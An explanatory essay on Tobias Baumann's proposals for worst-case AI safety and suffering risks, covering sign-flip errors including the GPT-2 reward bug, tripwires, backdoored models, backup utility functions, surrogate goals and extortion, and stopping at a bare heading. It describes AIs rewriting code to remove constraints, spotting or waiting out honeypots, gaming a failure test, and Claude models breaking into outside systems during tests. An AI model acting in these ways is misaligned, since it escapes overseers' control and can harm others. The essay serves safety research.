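# Tobias Baumann's "Focus areas of worst-case AI safety" and the suffering risks it addresses

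## What is the essay, and which AI failures is it meant to prevent?

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* is a short essay that Tobias Baumann published in September 2017 on his website about suffering risks. Baumann writes about how to reduce suffering in the long-term future, and he later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research organisation with that aim. The essay lists six directions for technical research that might stop advanced artificial intelligence from causing suffering on an enormous scale. Baumann claims credit only for collecting the ideas, relating them to suffering and suggesting further work, and he warns that many or all of them may prove infeasible.

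An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Alignment means designing AI systems so that they reliably pursue what humans want. Worst-case AI safety has the narrower aim of making AI systems reliably avoid s-risks through technical work, whether or not those systems share human values. Much of the writing on both subjects treats an AI as an idealised agent that maximises a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Today's language models contain no such rule in any simple form, so arguments that depend on one apply to them only in part.

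Baumann describes the disasters only briefly in the essay. He mentions mindcrime (harm to sentient minds that an AI creates or simulates inside its own computations) under two of his six headings and extortion under three, each time as an example of what a safeguard should catch. He does not mention an AI whose goal has been reversed, the scenario that readers now often associate with this literature. The failures are described in other texts, some earlier and some later.

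### Gloor's case for fail-safe measures

Baumann credits the general approach to Lukas Gloor. Gloor's *Suffering-focused AI safety* (2016), a report of the Foundational Research Institute (now the Center on Long-Term Risk), starts from how much has to go right for advanced AI to produce a very good future. The right people have to build the first dominant AI, know how to give it values, and have a satisfying description of those values. They may also need to solve problems in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and to guard against failures that nobody has foreseen. Failing at any of these can spoil the result, but some failures are far worse than others. Gloor proposes identifying the worst outcomes and avoiding them, because this should be easier than achieving one of the few very good outcomes.

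This is the thinking behind fail-safe measures, which limit the damage if alignment fails. Gloor suggests that researchers could first solve the alignment problems whose partial solutions are most dangerous, or focus on the AI designs that would do the most harm if control were lost. They could also arrange for a "graceful" failure, for instance with a simple backup goal that takes over when the main goal fails a safety check. For systems still being tested, he proposes dummy goals that are easy to program, interesting enough for researchers to use in measuring progress, and fairly harmless if the system unexpectedly becomes very powerful. Both the backup goal and the dummy goal appear in Baumann's list a year later.

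Gloor partly concedes a gap in this argument. Avoiding a bad region is easier than hitting a target only if someone can identify the region and has some control over the AI. If developers have no control over an AI, they can't make it keep to a backup goal either. Gloor admits that fail-safes are harder to arrange in projects whose developers aren't interested in safety.

### Suffering as a by-product

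In a companion post, *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), Baumann divides the dangers that worst-case safety has to prevent into three kinds: suffering that an AI creates as a means to some other end, threats that other agents make against the AI, and threats that the AI itself makes or carries out.

Gloor gives the most detailed account of the first of these. An AI might have a goal that has nothing to do with sentient beings, such as making paperclips. Almost any large goal gives it a reason to gather resources, most of which are in space. To reach and use them, it needs factories, machines that work and do research, and computers to plan with. Some of the processes that run this machinery might be capable of suffering; Gloor calls them suffering subroutines. The AI might also simulate the evolution of life many times over to learn how human societies behave, or how common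 alien civilisations are and what they are likely to value. If the simulations were detailed enough, the creatures in them would feel pain, which is called mindcrime. This can happen even if the AI has no interest in the pain, as long as the process is slightly useful and nothing in the AI's goals counts against it.

Each step in this argument is conditional, and the weakest is the claim that such processes would suffer. Gloor supports it by pointing out that evolution has produced many sentient minds, which he takes as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind produce one that can suffer. He grants that nobody knows whether a worker process would perform best if it sometimes suffered. The argument rests mainly on scale, because if even a small share of the resources of many galaxies went into processes that suffer, the total suffering would far exceed anything in history.

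An AI designed to make as many paperclips as possible can use all available matter for that goal, so every simulation it runs leaves it with fewer paperclips. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip, or to keep its own reward signal at the maximum, gives up almost nothing by devoting whole galaxies to precautionary research. On this reasoning, the AI with the smaller ambition could, counterintuitively, cause more suffering. Gloor concludes that safety work on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, might be especially valuable, because such systems may come to pursue only the reward signal. He adds in a footnote that easily satisfied AIs may also be easier to bargain with, which is a point in their favor.

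### Threats, and how one comes to be carried out

The other two parts of Baumann's division concern conflict. A threat here is an announcement that one agent will harm another unless the other gives something up, where carrying out the harm has no other benefit. The last condition separates threats from ordinary fighting. Gloor imagines AIs from different civilisations meeting in space and going to war over resources, and the winner of such a war at least gains territory. An agent that carries out a threat gains nothing by it at that moment, so it is not obvious why a rational agent ever would.

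Baumann's companion post names escalating conflict as a danger but doesn't trace the steps, which follow from the definition. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one AI wants resources that a second AI holds, and both value them at 10 units. The first AI works out what the second cares about most and threatens to do damage worth 1,000 units to the second unless it hands over the resources. Carrying out the threat would leave the first AI 1 unit worse off. If the second AI expects the first to back down, it can safely refuse.

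So the threatener has to commit itself beforehand, perhaps by altering its own program so that the harm automatically follows a refusal, and it has to let the target see this. It then gains 10 units whenever a target yields and loses 1 whenever a target refuses. It breaks even if one target in eleven yields, so it could still gain overall while nearly ten in eleven threats ended with the harm being done.

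In a single encounter, the target does better to yield if it thinks the chance of execution is above 1 in 100, because the expected damage then exceeds the 10 units at stake. But yielding shows that threats work. Nobody profits from threatening an agent known never to yield, so the target also has a reason to commit itself in advance. If both sides commit before learning that the other has done the same, or if one commits because it takes the other's commitment for a bluff, neither can back down. The threatener then loses 1 unit and the target loses 1,000, though both would have preferred almost any settlement.

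Whether a loss of 1,000 units is an s-risk depends on what the harm consists of. An effective threat against an agent that cares about sentient beings is to make such beings suffer, and an AI with enough computing power could do that by simulating them. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, explains this in terms of the AI's utility function, V. If the AI maximises V and its designers have not made it immune to extortion, the most effective threat against it is the outcome with the lowest possible V. Extortion of a paperclip maximiser is less dangerous because the extortionist would threaten its paperclips. An AI that shares human values therefore still needs protection, and surrogate goals are one attempt to provide it. They are meant to redirect threats towards something harmless.

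These arguments are theoretical and assume idealised agents. Their weakest assumption is probably that a threatener can commit to carrying out its threat in a way the target can verify. Most threats are bluffs without such a commitment. But if such commitments are possible, the two sides could perhaps also commit to a peaceful bargain, and the danger comes mainly from the order in which they commit and from misjudging each other. The suffering happens whichever side built the system that failed, and Baumann regards threats against the AI and threats by the AI as, at first sight, about equally important.

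### Near misses

Baumann's three parts don't obviously cover the near miss, a failure that Gloor had already described in 2016. In a near miss, an AI's goals are almost the intended ones, but the error makes the outcome worse than unrelated goals would. Gloor's example is an AI that tries to fill the universe with beings in conditions meant to be good for them, but a programming mistake or a loophole has made the conditions bad. The suffering is part of what the AI is built to produce, rather than a tool or a threat.

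Brian Tomasik, a writer on the ethics of suffering whom Gloor credits with the central idea of the 2016 report, later worked out two cases. In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function, V, and its operators tell it to maximise V. Then a cosmic ray strikes its memory and reverses a sign, so the AI maximises −V, which is the same as minimising V. It spreads through the galaxies producing whatever humans most abhor. An extreme near miss like this is a sign flip. The result is worse if the designers captured human values more accurately, because −V then specifies more exactly what humans abhor.

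Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example and hopes that it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would deal with errors caused by cosmic rays. Human mistakes with a minus sign worry him slightly more, though independent teams could each specify the utility function and compare results. As an everyday parallel, he cites Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, where an IT staff member told a colleague that a phishing email was "legitimate" and, by his own account, had meant to type "illegitimate". Either the correct word or gibberish would have protected the account, but the nearly correct answer let the hackers in.

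MisconfiguredMinds is the milder case and, in Tomasik's view, perhaps slightly more realistic. Humans ask an AI to fill the reachable universe with happy creatures, but its model of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it makes creatures with somewhat abnormal brains who live with depression, anxiety or worse. The suffering would still fill the reachable universe, but it would be far less concentrated than in SignFlip because the AI isn't searching for the worst possible state.

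Tomasik uses SignFlip in an uncomfortable calculation. If the most suffering the future could contain is 1, and the default future contains a millionth of that, an AI with values opposed to suffering can prevent a millionth at most. If its sign flips, it produces the full amount. If p is the probability of a flip, the expected benefit is (1 − p) × 0.000001 and the expected harm is p × 0.999999. The two are equal when p is one in a million. Above that, on these assumptions, giving the AI values opposed to suffering does more harm than good.

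Reversing an AI's goal matters little to someone who wants more of a rare thing, such as paperclips, because hardly any would have existed anyway, but someone who wants less of a rare thing has little to gain and a vast amount to lose. The calculation assumes that an unflipped AI removes all the default suffering, which favors the anti-suffering AI. If it removed only half, the threshold probability of a sign error would fall to about one in two million. But the starting figure of a millionth is invented. If the default future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, the threshold would rise to one in a thousand, and a sign error would have to be much more likely before it mattered.

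Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and says he has no settled view on whether concern for suffering is harmful overall. He suspects that it is quite positive, at least among people who can research such questions, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI. He does not claim that near misses are the main source of s-risk. An AI like the one in MisconfiguredMinds might have absorbed enough of human values to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would run torture simulations if they were useful. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand sentience so badly that they created very little of it.

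Baumann draws a curve for the risk of near misses alone. The risk is about zero with no alignment research, because the AI's goals are nowhere near human values, and zero again with perfect alignment. It peaks somewhere in between, so more research could raise or lower the risk depending on which side of the peak the world is on, and nobody knows which side that is.

### The GPT-2 bug

A small sign flip has happened in practice. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes using human ratings to adjust a language model with 774 million parameters that was already trained on a large body of text. People compared four continuations of a passage and picked the best. About 5,000 such comparisons were enough to train the model to write with, for example, positive sentiment. The training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. This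 KL penalty keeps the text natural.

While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI writes that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while still writing fluent English. (A reversed penalty would seem to push a model away from natural language, and OpenAI doesn't show the calculation in its post.) Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon learned to write nothing else. In OpenAI's words, the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The developers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They remarked that a cord like the one Toyota gives its factory workers, which would have let any rater stop the process, might have prevented the problem.

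*The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Writer, describes a researcher who makes a typo and creates an evil AI. The original incident was less dramatic, but it shows that an ordinary programming error can reverse a learned goal while leaving the system's competence intact. That had seemed the most contrived part of SignFlip. The bug is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because "bad" meant whatever a few raters had marked down and the model could only write text.

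In 2020, a user called Anirandis asked on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate about AI risk took place, whether the bug made a reversed goal in a far more powerful AI a serious possibility. Commenters disagreed. The most confident reply probably came from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, whom Anirandis later recalled asking a follow-up question. The commenter argued that people would switch such a system off, as OpenAI had done. He said that a system that starts with no knowledge and trains on the reverse of the intended goal would not learn fast enough to stop them, and most likely would not learn anything, which is what he had seen the many times he had made this mistake himself. He put the chance that such a system would kill everyone before anyone noticed at under one in a million, and said he went no lower only because he distrusts very small probabilities.

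A second commenter, whose name is missing from surviving copies of the exchange, first put the odds at roughly 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, then lowered them to about 1 in 30,000 after the reply. This commenter was still worried because the error had already occurred once, in an important system at a major company, and thought greater care in future would cut the odds by perhaps another factor of ten. Important AIs might also learn faster than expected, or their makers might be grossly negligent. Since checking code more carefully takes little effort, the commenter thought the problem deserved more attention. The first commenter agreed that sign errors would happen again but expected no large effect on the world, and feared that raising the alarm would mainly persuade machine-learning researchers that people who worry about AI are cranks.

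The two estimates seem to fall on opposite sides of Tomasik's threshold of one in a million, but the comparison is loose because his threshold concerns a universe filled with suffering, while the lower estimate concerns human extinction. The disagreement may lie more in the kind of system each side had in mind. The lower estimate was for an AI that starts from nothing. The same commenter allowed that the bug "seems possible" in an AI that already knows a great deal and is then given a goal, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way, and thought that in such a world the difficulty of stating the right goal would be the larger problem.

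GPT-2 fitted neither description. It had learned English before the faulty training began, so its output was fluent, but it acquired its goal gradually through training. Large language models since then have also learned broad knowledge first and preferences afterwards, so we can infer little about them from the figure for a blank-slate system. The advice to switch the system off is sounder, provided that somebody is awake to do it and the system is still in training. Anirandis came to think that developers would catch a reversed goal before release, and began to worry about what happens afterwards, citing an example from another user, Gwern. In it, a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but fails to update every program that relies on it, and a system still learning in live use starts to drive its target measure down.

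## What are the six research proposals, and could they work?

Most of the proposals in *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* are meant for systems that developers might no longer be able to switch off. Baumann offers the proposals as a first step, because nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or what form it will take.

### Redundant safety measures

Baumann's first proposal is to give an AI many safety measures, in the hope that at least one works even if each is unreliable. Engineers similarly make dangerous systems more reliable by duplicating important parts, as with backup generators, and by adding parts solely to limit the damage from one kind of failure, such as sprinklers. For an AI, Baumann suggests a hard-coded rule against creating large amounts of suffering, a term in the reward function that penalizes suffering, and a separate neural network that monitors for dangerous actions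 and shuts the system down. The AI could also have to get human approval before doing anything that tends to accompany suffering, such as creating new sentient beings.

He says this is probably a poor way to align an AI with human values. One reason is what alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. If a rule forbids the plan an AI ranks highest, the AI moves to its next choice that the rule allows, which is often a close variant with much the same fault. Forbidding bad plans one at a time therefore doesn't lead to a good one.

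The variant may still be good enough for preventing s-risks, however. Suppose a paperclip maximiser would simulate sentient creatures in detail to predict how its rivals will behave, but a rule forbids this. It instead uses cruder simulations that feel nothing and predict slightly less well. It still turns the Earth into paperclips, but it creates less suffering. This depends on the rule covering suffering itself. If the rule covers only what a detector recognises as suffering, the nearest unblocked strategy may be a simulation that suffers just as much but that the detector misses.

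In a footnote, Baumann says that a "never cause suffering" term works reliably only if the AI's other goals are bounded. Suppose those goals can yield at most 1,000 units of value in total and the smallest harm that counts is 1 unit of suffering. Any penalty above 1,000 per unit of suffering then suffices, because the penalty for even the smallest harm exceeds everything the AI could gain. If the gains are unbounded, no finite penalty is enough. With a penalty of a million per unit, the AI would still accept a plan that yields two million and causes 1 unit of suffering.

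Even the bounded version is reliable only against harm the AI is sure it will cause. If the AI puts the chance of causing 1 unit of suffering at 1 in 100, a penalty of 1,001 lowers a plan's expected value by only about 10, and the AI will go ahead with any plan that gains more than that. A penalty a hundred times larger would deter such plans, but the AI might then refuse to do almost anything, since nearly every action carries a small chance of harm. Baumann's alternative is a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates for different values vote on what the AI should do and the delegates opposed to suffering hold a large share of the votes, perhaps a majority.

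The bigger weakness, which Baumann treats as central, is that an AI has a reason to remove any constraint that gets in the way of its goals, for example by rewriting its own code. He doesn't want to rely mainly on the AI being unable to do this. If the constraint is part of the goals themselves, the AI has less reason to remove it, because it judges any change to its goals by its current goals. An AI whose goals already penalise suffering would expect more suffering if it deleted that penalty, and so would rate the deletion as a mistake. A separate neural network with an off switch lacks this protection. Baumann says nobody has a rigorous solution.

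AI companies have since taken up layered safety, usually under the name of defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among its core principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it when discussing misuse. They also show that the benefit of layering depends on whether the layers fail together. If ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they all fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques' weaknesses are shared.

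Baumann's four measures seem exposed to this problem because they all require a programmer, a detector or the AI itself to recognise suffering or some sign of it. One wrong idea of what suffering is could therefore make them all fail. Human approval is a partial exception, since a person might notice what the definition missed, but the AI asks for approval only when it encounters something on its list of warning signs.

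### Tripwires

A tripwire shuts down or destroys an AI that shows signs of dangerous activity. Baumann describes honeypots, which appear to let the AI gain something by forbidden means but trigger the shutdown if it tries. He would design some of them around the behaviour most likely to lead to s-risks. In one, the AI could apparently gain a lot by doing something that causes vast suffering, such as mindcrime. In another, it could apparently gain power by extortion. An AI could pass both tests and still be badly misaligned, so tripwires are better suited to preventing s-risks than to ensuring alignment.

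Baumann calls the approach "rather flaky", because a superintelligent AI might recognise any trap that humans can design and find a way around it. Recognising traps may not be enough, since an AI also has to be confident that a real opportunity is *not* a trap. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report on making AI systems cautious about resources, suggests that AIs which are not yet extremely powerful will know that any apparent chance to take over might be a test. If so, tripwires could deter AIs that suspect a test as well as catch those that don't. But an AI could also pass the test by waiting for a safer moment, so a tripwire that hasn't been triggered is weak evidence that the AI is safe.

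### Adversarial architectures

The third proposal adapts adversarial training, an idea Baumann takes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. One AI searches for situations in which a new AI might cause an s-risk. Developers use any it finds in the next round of training, and if it finds none, that is some evidence of safety. Baumann hopes this search would be more reliable than humans trying to think of every possible failure, and it can concentrate on the worst ones.

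He admits in a footnote that the method works best if the searching AI is more capable than the new one, but the new system is often the most capable one its developers have. A search that finds no problem may also be weak evidence that the system is safe. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on language models with a "backdoor", which makes them misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in their instructions. Adversarial training together with other standard methods could fail to remove the backdoor, and a search that never comes across the trigger would not detect it.

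Baumann also suggests a contest between teams of AI systems. Team A tries to convince a human judge that a plan is good, and Team B argues that it is flawed. He would add a Team C, which argues that carrying out the plan would be an s-risk. Without Team C, the judge might hear only about the plan's ordinary flaws and never ask whether it would cause enormous suffering.

The first two teams resemble AI debate, one of the seven techniques that Dung and Mai compare. Debate assumes that it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood, and there are proofs that, under idealised assumptions, honest argument wins even against a much stronger opponent. Team C would severely test whether the truth is easier to argue for. If a plan involves running a trillion simulations, the judge has to decide whether the simulations can suffer, and nobody knows how to check the answer. A team rewarded for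 persuading the judge would also have a reason to call every plan an s-risk. Baumann leaves the practical questions to further research and proposes starting with simplified versions.

### Detecting and formalizing suffering

All the proposals so far need a way to tell when something would suffer. This is a smaller task than describing everything humans value, but the usual definitions, such as a conscious experience with negative valence, are too vague to program. Baumann suggests working on a technical definition and, in the meantime, studying how well machine learning can detect suffering in images or text. His example is a system that Cambridge researchers built to assess how much pain sheep are in. Vets know a good deal about how a sheep in pain looks, so a machine can learn from their judgments. Nobody can supply such judgments for a simulated worker process inside an AI, which also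 has no face to examine.

For the definition, Baumann points to work by Caspar Oesterheld. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld 2016) gives a mathematical form to the view that morality is about satisfying preferences. It represents the physical world as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Oesterheld describes the result as a first step that is "not immediately applicable". *Towards a formalization of Hedonic well-being in physicalist world models* (Oesterheld 2018) is more relevant to suffering. Oesterheld assumes there that how well a being feels depends on how far it believes its preferences are fulfilled, and concedes that this probably doesn't capture the whole of well-being. Taken literally, the definition would let an AI relieve suffering by convincing beings that their preferences were fulfilled, even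 if they weren't.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, offers a more practical route. In representation engineering, as Dung and Mai describe it, researchers prompt a model with material about a concept such as honesty, look for the internal activity that goes with it, and strengthen or weaken that activity to change the model's behaviour. They could try the same with suffering. This might reveal when a model represents suffering as humans describe it, but would not settle whether a computation involves suffering. The method may also fail if a dangerous behaviour isn't linked to any stable pattern inside the model.

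Baumann would also like a formal account of extortion, so that a safeguard could forbid it while allowing trade. The two can look alike, since a shopkeeper says "pay me or you get no bread" and a racketeer says "pay me or I burn your shop." One test is whether refusing leaves you worse off than if the other person had not been there, which is true of the racketeer but not the shopkeeper. This test depends on an agreed starting point. Suppose a supplier has given a customer free deliveries for years and now demands payment to continue. The supplier is threatening a loss if the starting point is last year's arrangement, but offering a service if it is no arrangement at all.

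The definition of a threat avoids that difficulty because it depends on whether the harm benefits the person who carries it out, but this creates another problem. A racketeer who also wants the land under a shop gains a little from burning the shop down, so his threat would no longer count as a pure one. Baumann says that a rigorous definition of extortion "remains elusive". Without one, a safeguard could block useful bargains or let through threats disguised as bargains.

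### Backup utility functions

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* summarises the fifth proposal, which also comes from Oesterheld. The proposal assumes that advanced AI is an agent guided by a utility function. If the main function "fails", the AI falls back on a second, more cautious one that gives more weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. The second function could, for instance, be risk-averse, so that the AI prefers compromise with other agents to conflict. Baumann notes that such a fallback would be safer but not ideal. It doesn't have to produce a good future, so it could be much simpler than a full account of human values.

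The two functions can be written as one:

U = U₁ if the main function passes a test, and U₂ if it fails.

The fallback is then part of the AI's goal from the start, which might remove its incentive to resist the change, depending on the test. If the AI can achieve 100 units under U₁ but only 10 under U₂, and can influence the result, it gains 90 units by making sure the main function appears to pass. The test would have to concern something the AI can't affect, such as a fact about its original design. Baumann leaves open how to recognise failure. Gloor, who proposed an earlier version of the idea called "backup goal functions", says it is also difficult to find safety criteria that people with different values could all accept.

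The copy of *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog omits the section on this proposal, including its footnote about risk aversion, so it has only five proposals. It also has a footnote that the version on Baumann's own site lacks, explaining that "cosmically significant" suffering means significant compared with the future suffering that people can expect to influence.

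Forethought has since developed a related idea in detail, though without a fallback that has to be triggered. The report recommends training AIs from the start to value each additional dollar less than the one before. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is to make a misaligned AI willing to accept payment for cooperating. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, would cooperate only for more than half the universe. The report compares this with an AI whose utility from w dollars is

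u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never exceeds 1, however large w becomes. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay, an offer of about $394 is enough.

According to the report, risk aversion might be easier to instil than good values, mainly because trainers can calculate exactly which gamble a risk-averse AI should choose and because many different degrees of risk aversion would work. Early experiments suggest that caution learned on small gambles carries over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous ones. But an AI would still rebel if it thought its rebellion was more likely to succeed than humans were to pay it.

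Forethought raises a problem that is more troubling from the point of view of s-risks. A risk-averse AI that cares only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining risk aversion with the unconstrained pursuit of welfare. Risk aversion might also make an AI easier to threaten, because a cautious agent will give up more to avoid a disaster.

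### Why not simply align the AI?

One objection to fallback goals, and to any other change to a misaligned AI, is that anyone with that much influence over the AI could presumably align it. Julian Stastny, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, addresses this objection in *Plan B* (2025), a talk about experiments on training language models to fail less severely. He gives several reasons to think that people could have some influence over an AI without being able to align it.

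One proposal concerns an AI that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. It would behave equally well whether it secretly wanted only paperclips or also wanted to hurt other agents. Training doesn't determine which of these it wants, so developers may be able to change that. The AI's hidden aims probably also share some internal mechanisms with its outward behaviour, so training that changes the behaviour may change the aims a little. Some aims are also compatible. For example, an AI that wants paperclips loses little by making them red if somebody else wants red things.

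Stastny and colleagues first trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to write "MEOW MEOW MEOW" when it was given a trigger. They then trained it, without the trigger, to answer every request in lowercase. In some versions of the experiment, this second round of training removed the triggered behaviour. In one version the behaviour survived completely, but about half the time the model wrote the meows in lowercase, which it had never done before. The training had changed how the model misbehaved without stopping the misbehaviour. It had also made the model answer ordinary requests in lowercase, so in the main experiment they looked for a more useful change with fewer side effects.

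That experiment used three open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model to answer harmful requests usefully when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. In a second stage, again without the trigger, they trained it to prefer refusing harmful requests to giving useless answers, and useless answers to useful ones. They also trained it to keep answering harmless requests helpfully. Another language model then judged how useful the models' answers to harmful requests were when the trigger was present.

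Training on refusals alone barely changed these answers. Plan B greatly reduced the number of highly harmful ones, mostly by making the answers less useful, but some remained. The models did about as well as before on two general benchmarks. They became somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the extra answers were almost never useful. Stastny wanted AI companies to test this side effect thoroughly before using the method.

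Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested a simpler explanation. The useless answers may have damaged the triggered behaviour because training a model on text it would hardly ever write can disturb it in many ways. To test this, the researchers replaced the useless answers with refusals in German. At first this was very effective, apparently because the English refusals all used one stock sentence, which made a sudden switch to German very surprising. When they repeated the training with more natural refusals, German still did better than the standard method, but Plan B did better than German. Unusual training data may therefore explain some of the benefit, but probably not all of it.

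Stastny was unsure what to conclude. One colleague saw the work as ordinary alignment research, since a better version of the method might remove harmful answers altogether. It could also be a backup plan, or a second layer of protection against misuse. The experiment suggests that training can make a failure milder when it can't prevent it, which is what Baumann's proposals need. But the researchers had installed the bad behaviour themselves, and an AI that cared about the outcome might hold on to such behaviour more firmly. They also didn't try to make a model less spiteful or less willing to carry out threats, the kind of change that would matter for s-risks.

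*Training with Honeypots*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, has the same aim. The researchers train models for safety using "honeypots", answers that look harmful to automated safety checks but are of little practical use. They report that harmful failures became rarer and less serious. This evidence, too, is about misuse of language models and applies only indirectly to an AI with dangerous goals of its own.

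### Benign test environments

Baumann's last proposal applies Gloor's dummy goals to systems still being tested, with the narrower aim of preventing a system that escapes from creating astronomical suffering. He adds that developers could try to test an AI without letting it model other minds, because both mindcrime and extortion depend on that ability. He doubts this is possible, and for large language models it seems too late, since they learn from text in which people describe their thoughts and feelings. He also admits that a test has to be complex enough to show what an advanced system can do.

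Tests do sometimes fail to contain the system being tested. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests, after a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found no sign that the models pursued any goal beyond the exercise of breaking into a target computer and retrieving a secret. A dummy goal would have been less dangerous, but it could not have shown how good the models were at breaking into computers.

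## Can surrogate goals keep threats from causing suffering?

A surrogate goal is an extra goal, harmless if violated, that an agent adopts so that threats will target it instead of what the agent really cares about. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann named it in a December 2017 post, three months after *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, and thanked Oesterheld for first raising it with him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, independently described a similar idea in the Arbital entry on hyperexistential risk.

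### The platinum sphere

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her utility function from U to

U′ = U + V,

where V gives a very low score to any world that contains a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she now dreads the sphere as much as death, Bob can get the same money by threatening to make one. Alice may still pay, and Baumann wants her to respond to threats just as she did before. But if she refuses and Bob goes through with it, she is still alive, in a world with one more platinum sphere.

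Some invented numbers illustrate the benefit. Suppose that the threatener loses 100 by carrying out a threat, that this harms the target by 1,000, and that targets refuse 5% of threats, all of which the threatener then carries out. The expected harm per threat is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Now suppose the target has a working surrogate goal, and the threatener also loses 100 by violating it. The target still refuses 5% of the time, so the threatener still expects to lose 5 per threat by carrying threats out, and gains as much as before from targets who yield. The threatener's incentives haven't changed, but the expected harm to what the target originally cared about falls from 50 to zero.

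With a surrogate goal, the target still loses as much to extortion, and a malicious threatener still profits. Baumann accepts this because he only wants to prevent the worst outcome, and he suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences. He has advanced AI in mind, since people can't easily choose to fear something like a sphere. But he wonders whether strong reactions to the burning of flags or holy books work somewhat like surrogate goals, with the burning standing in for real harm to a country or religion.

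### What a surrogate goal has to get right

When nobody is threatening her, Alice should behave as she did before adopting the surrogate goal. Platinum spheres of that exact size don't occur naturally, so she doesn't need to use resources to prevent them. She could also arrange to object to a sphere only if somebody makes it to carry out a threat, but then she would need a reliable way to tell threats from trade, and nobody has one.

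Bob should also have no reason to keep threatening her life. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, a single death threat would target both goals. Even if the surrogate goal were unrelated, Bob might threaten both death and the sphere to strengthen the threat. Baumann's remedy is to have her object more to larger spheres, so that Bob can strengthen the threat by making the sphere bigger instead.

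The surrogate goal has to be credible, because Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes about Alice. If he thinks the sphere is a ruse, he threatens her life, and she is no worse off than if she had never changed. Once Alice dreads the sphere, she has a reason to hide it, so it is easier to announce the change before making it. Establishing a credible surrogate goal may be simpler for AI systems, since a threatener might be able to simulate the AI to check its goals, or developers could build in the surrogate goal from the start.

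Finally, adopting a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If making a platinum sphere is safer for Bob than murder, which is illegal, Alice invites more extortion. If it is harder, threateners are worse off and may punish her for the change by attacking her original goals. Because the balance also shifts with circumstances (better mining could make platinum cheap, for example), Baumann suggests a rule that picks a suitable surrogate goal for each situation.

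### Private information and many agents

Alice can't set this balance exactly, because only Bob knows what it would take him to carry out each threat. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann considers making the surrogate goal a somewhat more attractive target, to leave a margin for what Alice doesn't know. A wider margin deflects more threats but also strengthens Bob's bargaining position.

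Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models this trade-off. Let θ_O be Bob's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ_S his payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. He threatens the surrogate only if θ_S is larger. If p is the probability that he carries out a threat and T is the harm to Alice's original goal, the surrogate goal benefits her by

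p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O),

and her expected loss in bargaining is

α × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2,

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. In Baumann's example the two payoffs vary independently, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If their averages are equal, Bob threatens the surrogate half the time. Raising the surrogate's average by 2 increases this to about 92%, but it also makes the bargaining loss about 3.6 times as large. For some values of p, T and α, no margin makes the surrogate goal worthwhile. It is most likely to pay when T is very large, as it would be for an s-risk.

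Making Alice's surrogate goal credible also conflicts with leaving her other behaviour unchanged. People usually infer what an agent values from what it does. Alice often acts to stay alive and never does anything about platinum spheres, so Bob has good evidence that she values survival and none that she cares about spheres. She could put resources into preventing spheres to convince him, but that would be a waste by the standards of her original goals. Baumann hopes that AI systems can make their goals visible in some other way.

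Having many agents creates more difficulties. Suppose Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. A threat to make Alice's sphere now pressures only Alice, while a threat to kill her pressures the whole family, so Bob may prefer the death threat. If they all choose the same sphere instead, agents whose interests only partly overlap may lose resources to threats that would otherwise have targeted somebody else. Baumann proposes a shared scheme in which agents with similar original goals adopt similar surrogates, and those with different goals adopt different ones. He doesn't know how agents would agree on such a scheme, or why each would stick to it when a rarer surrogate goal might attract fewer threats.

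### Would an AI keep the goal, and would it help with a sign flip?

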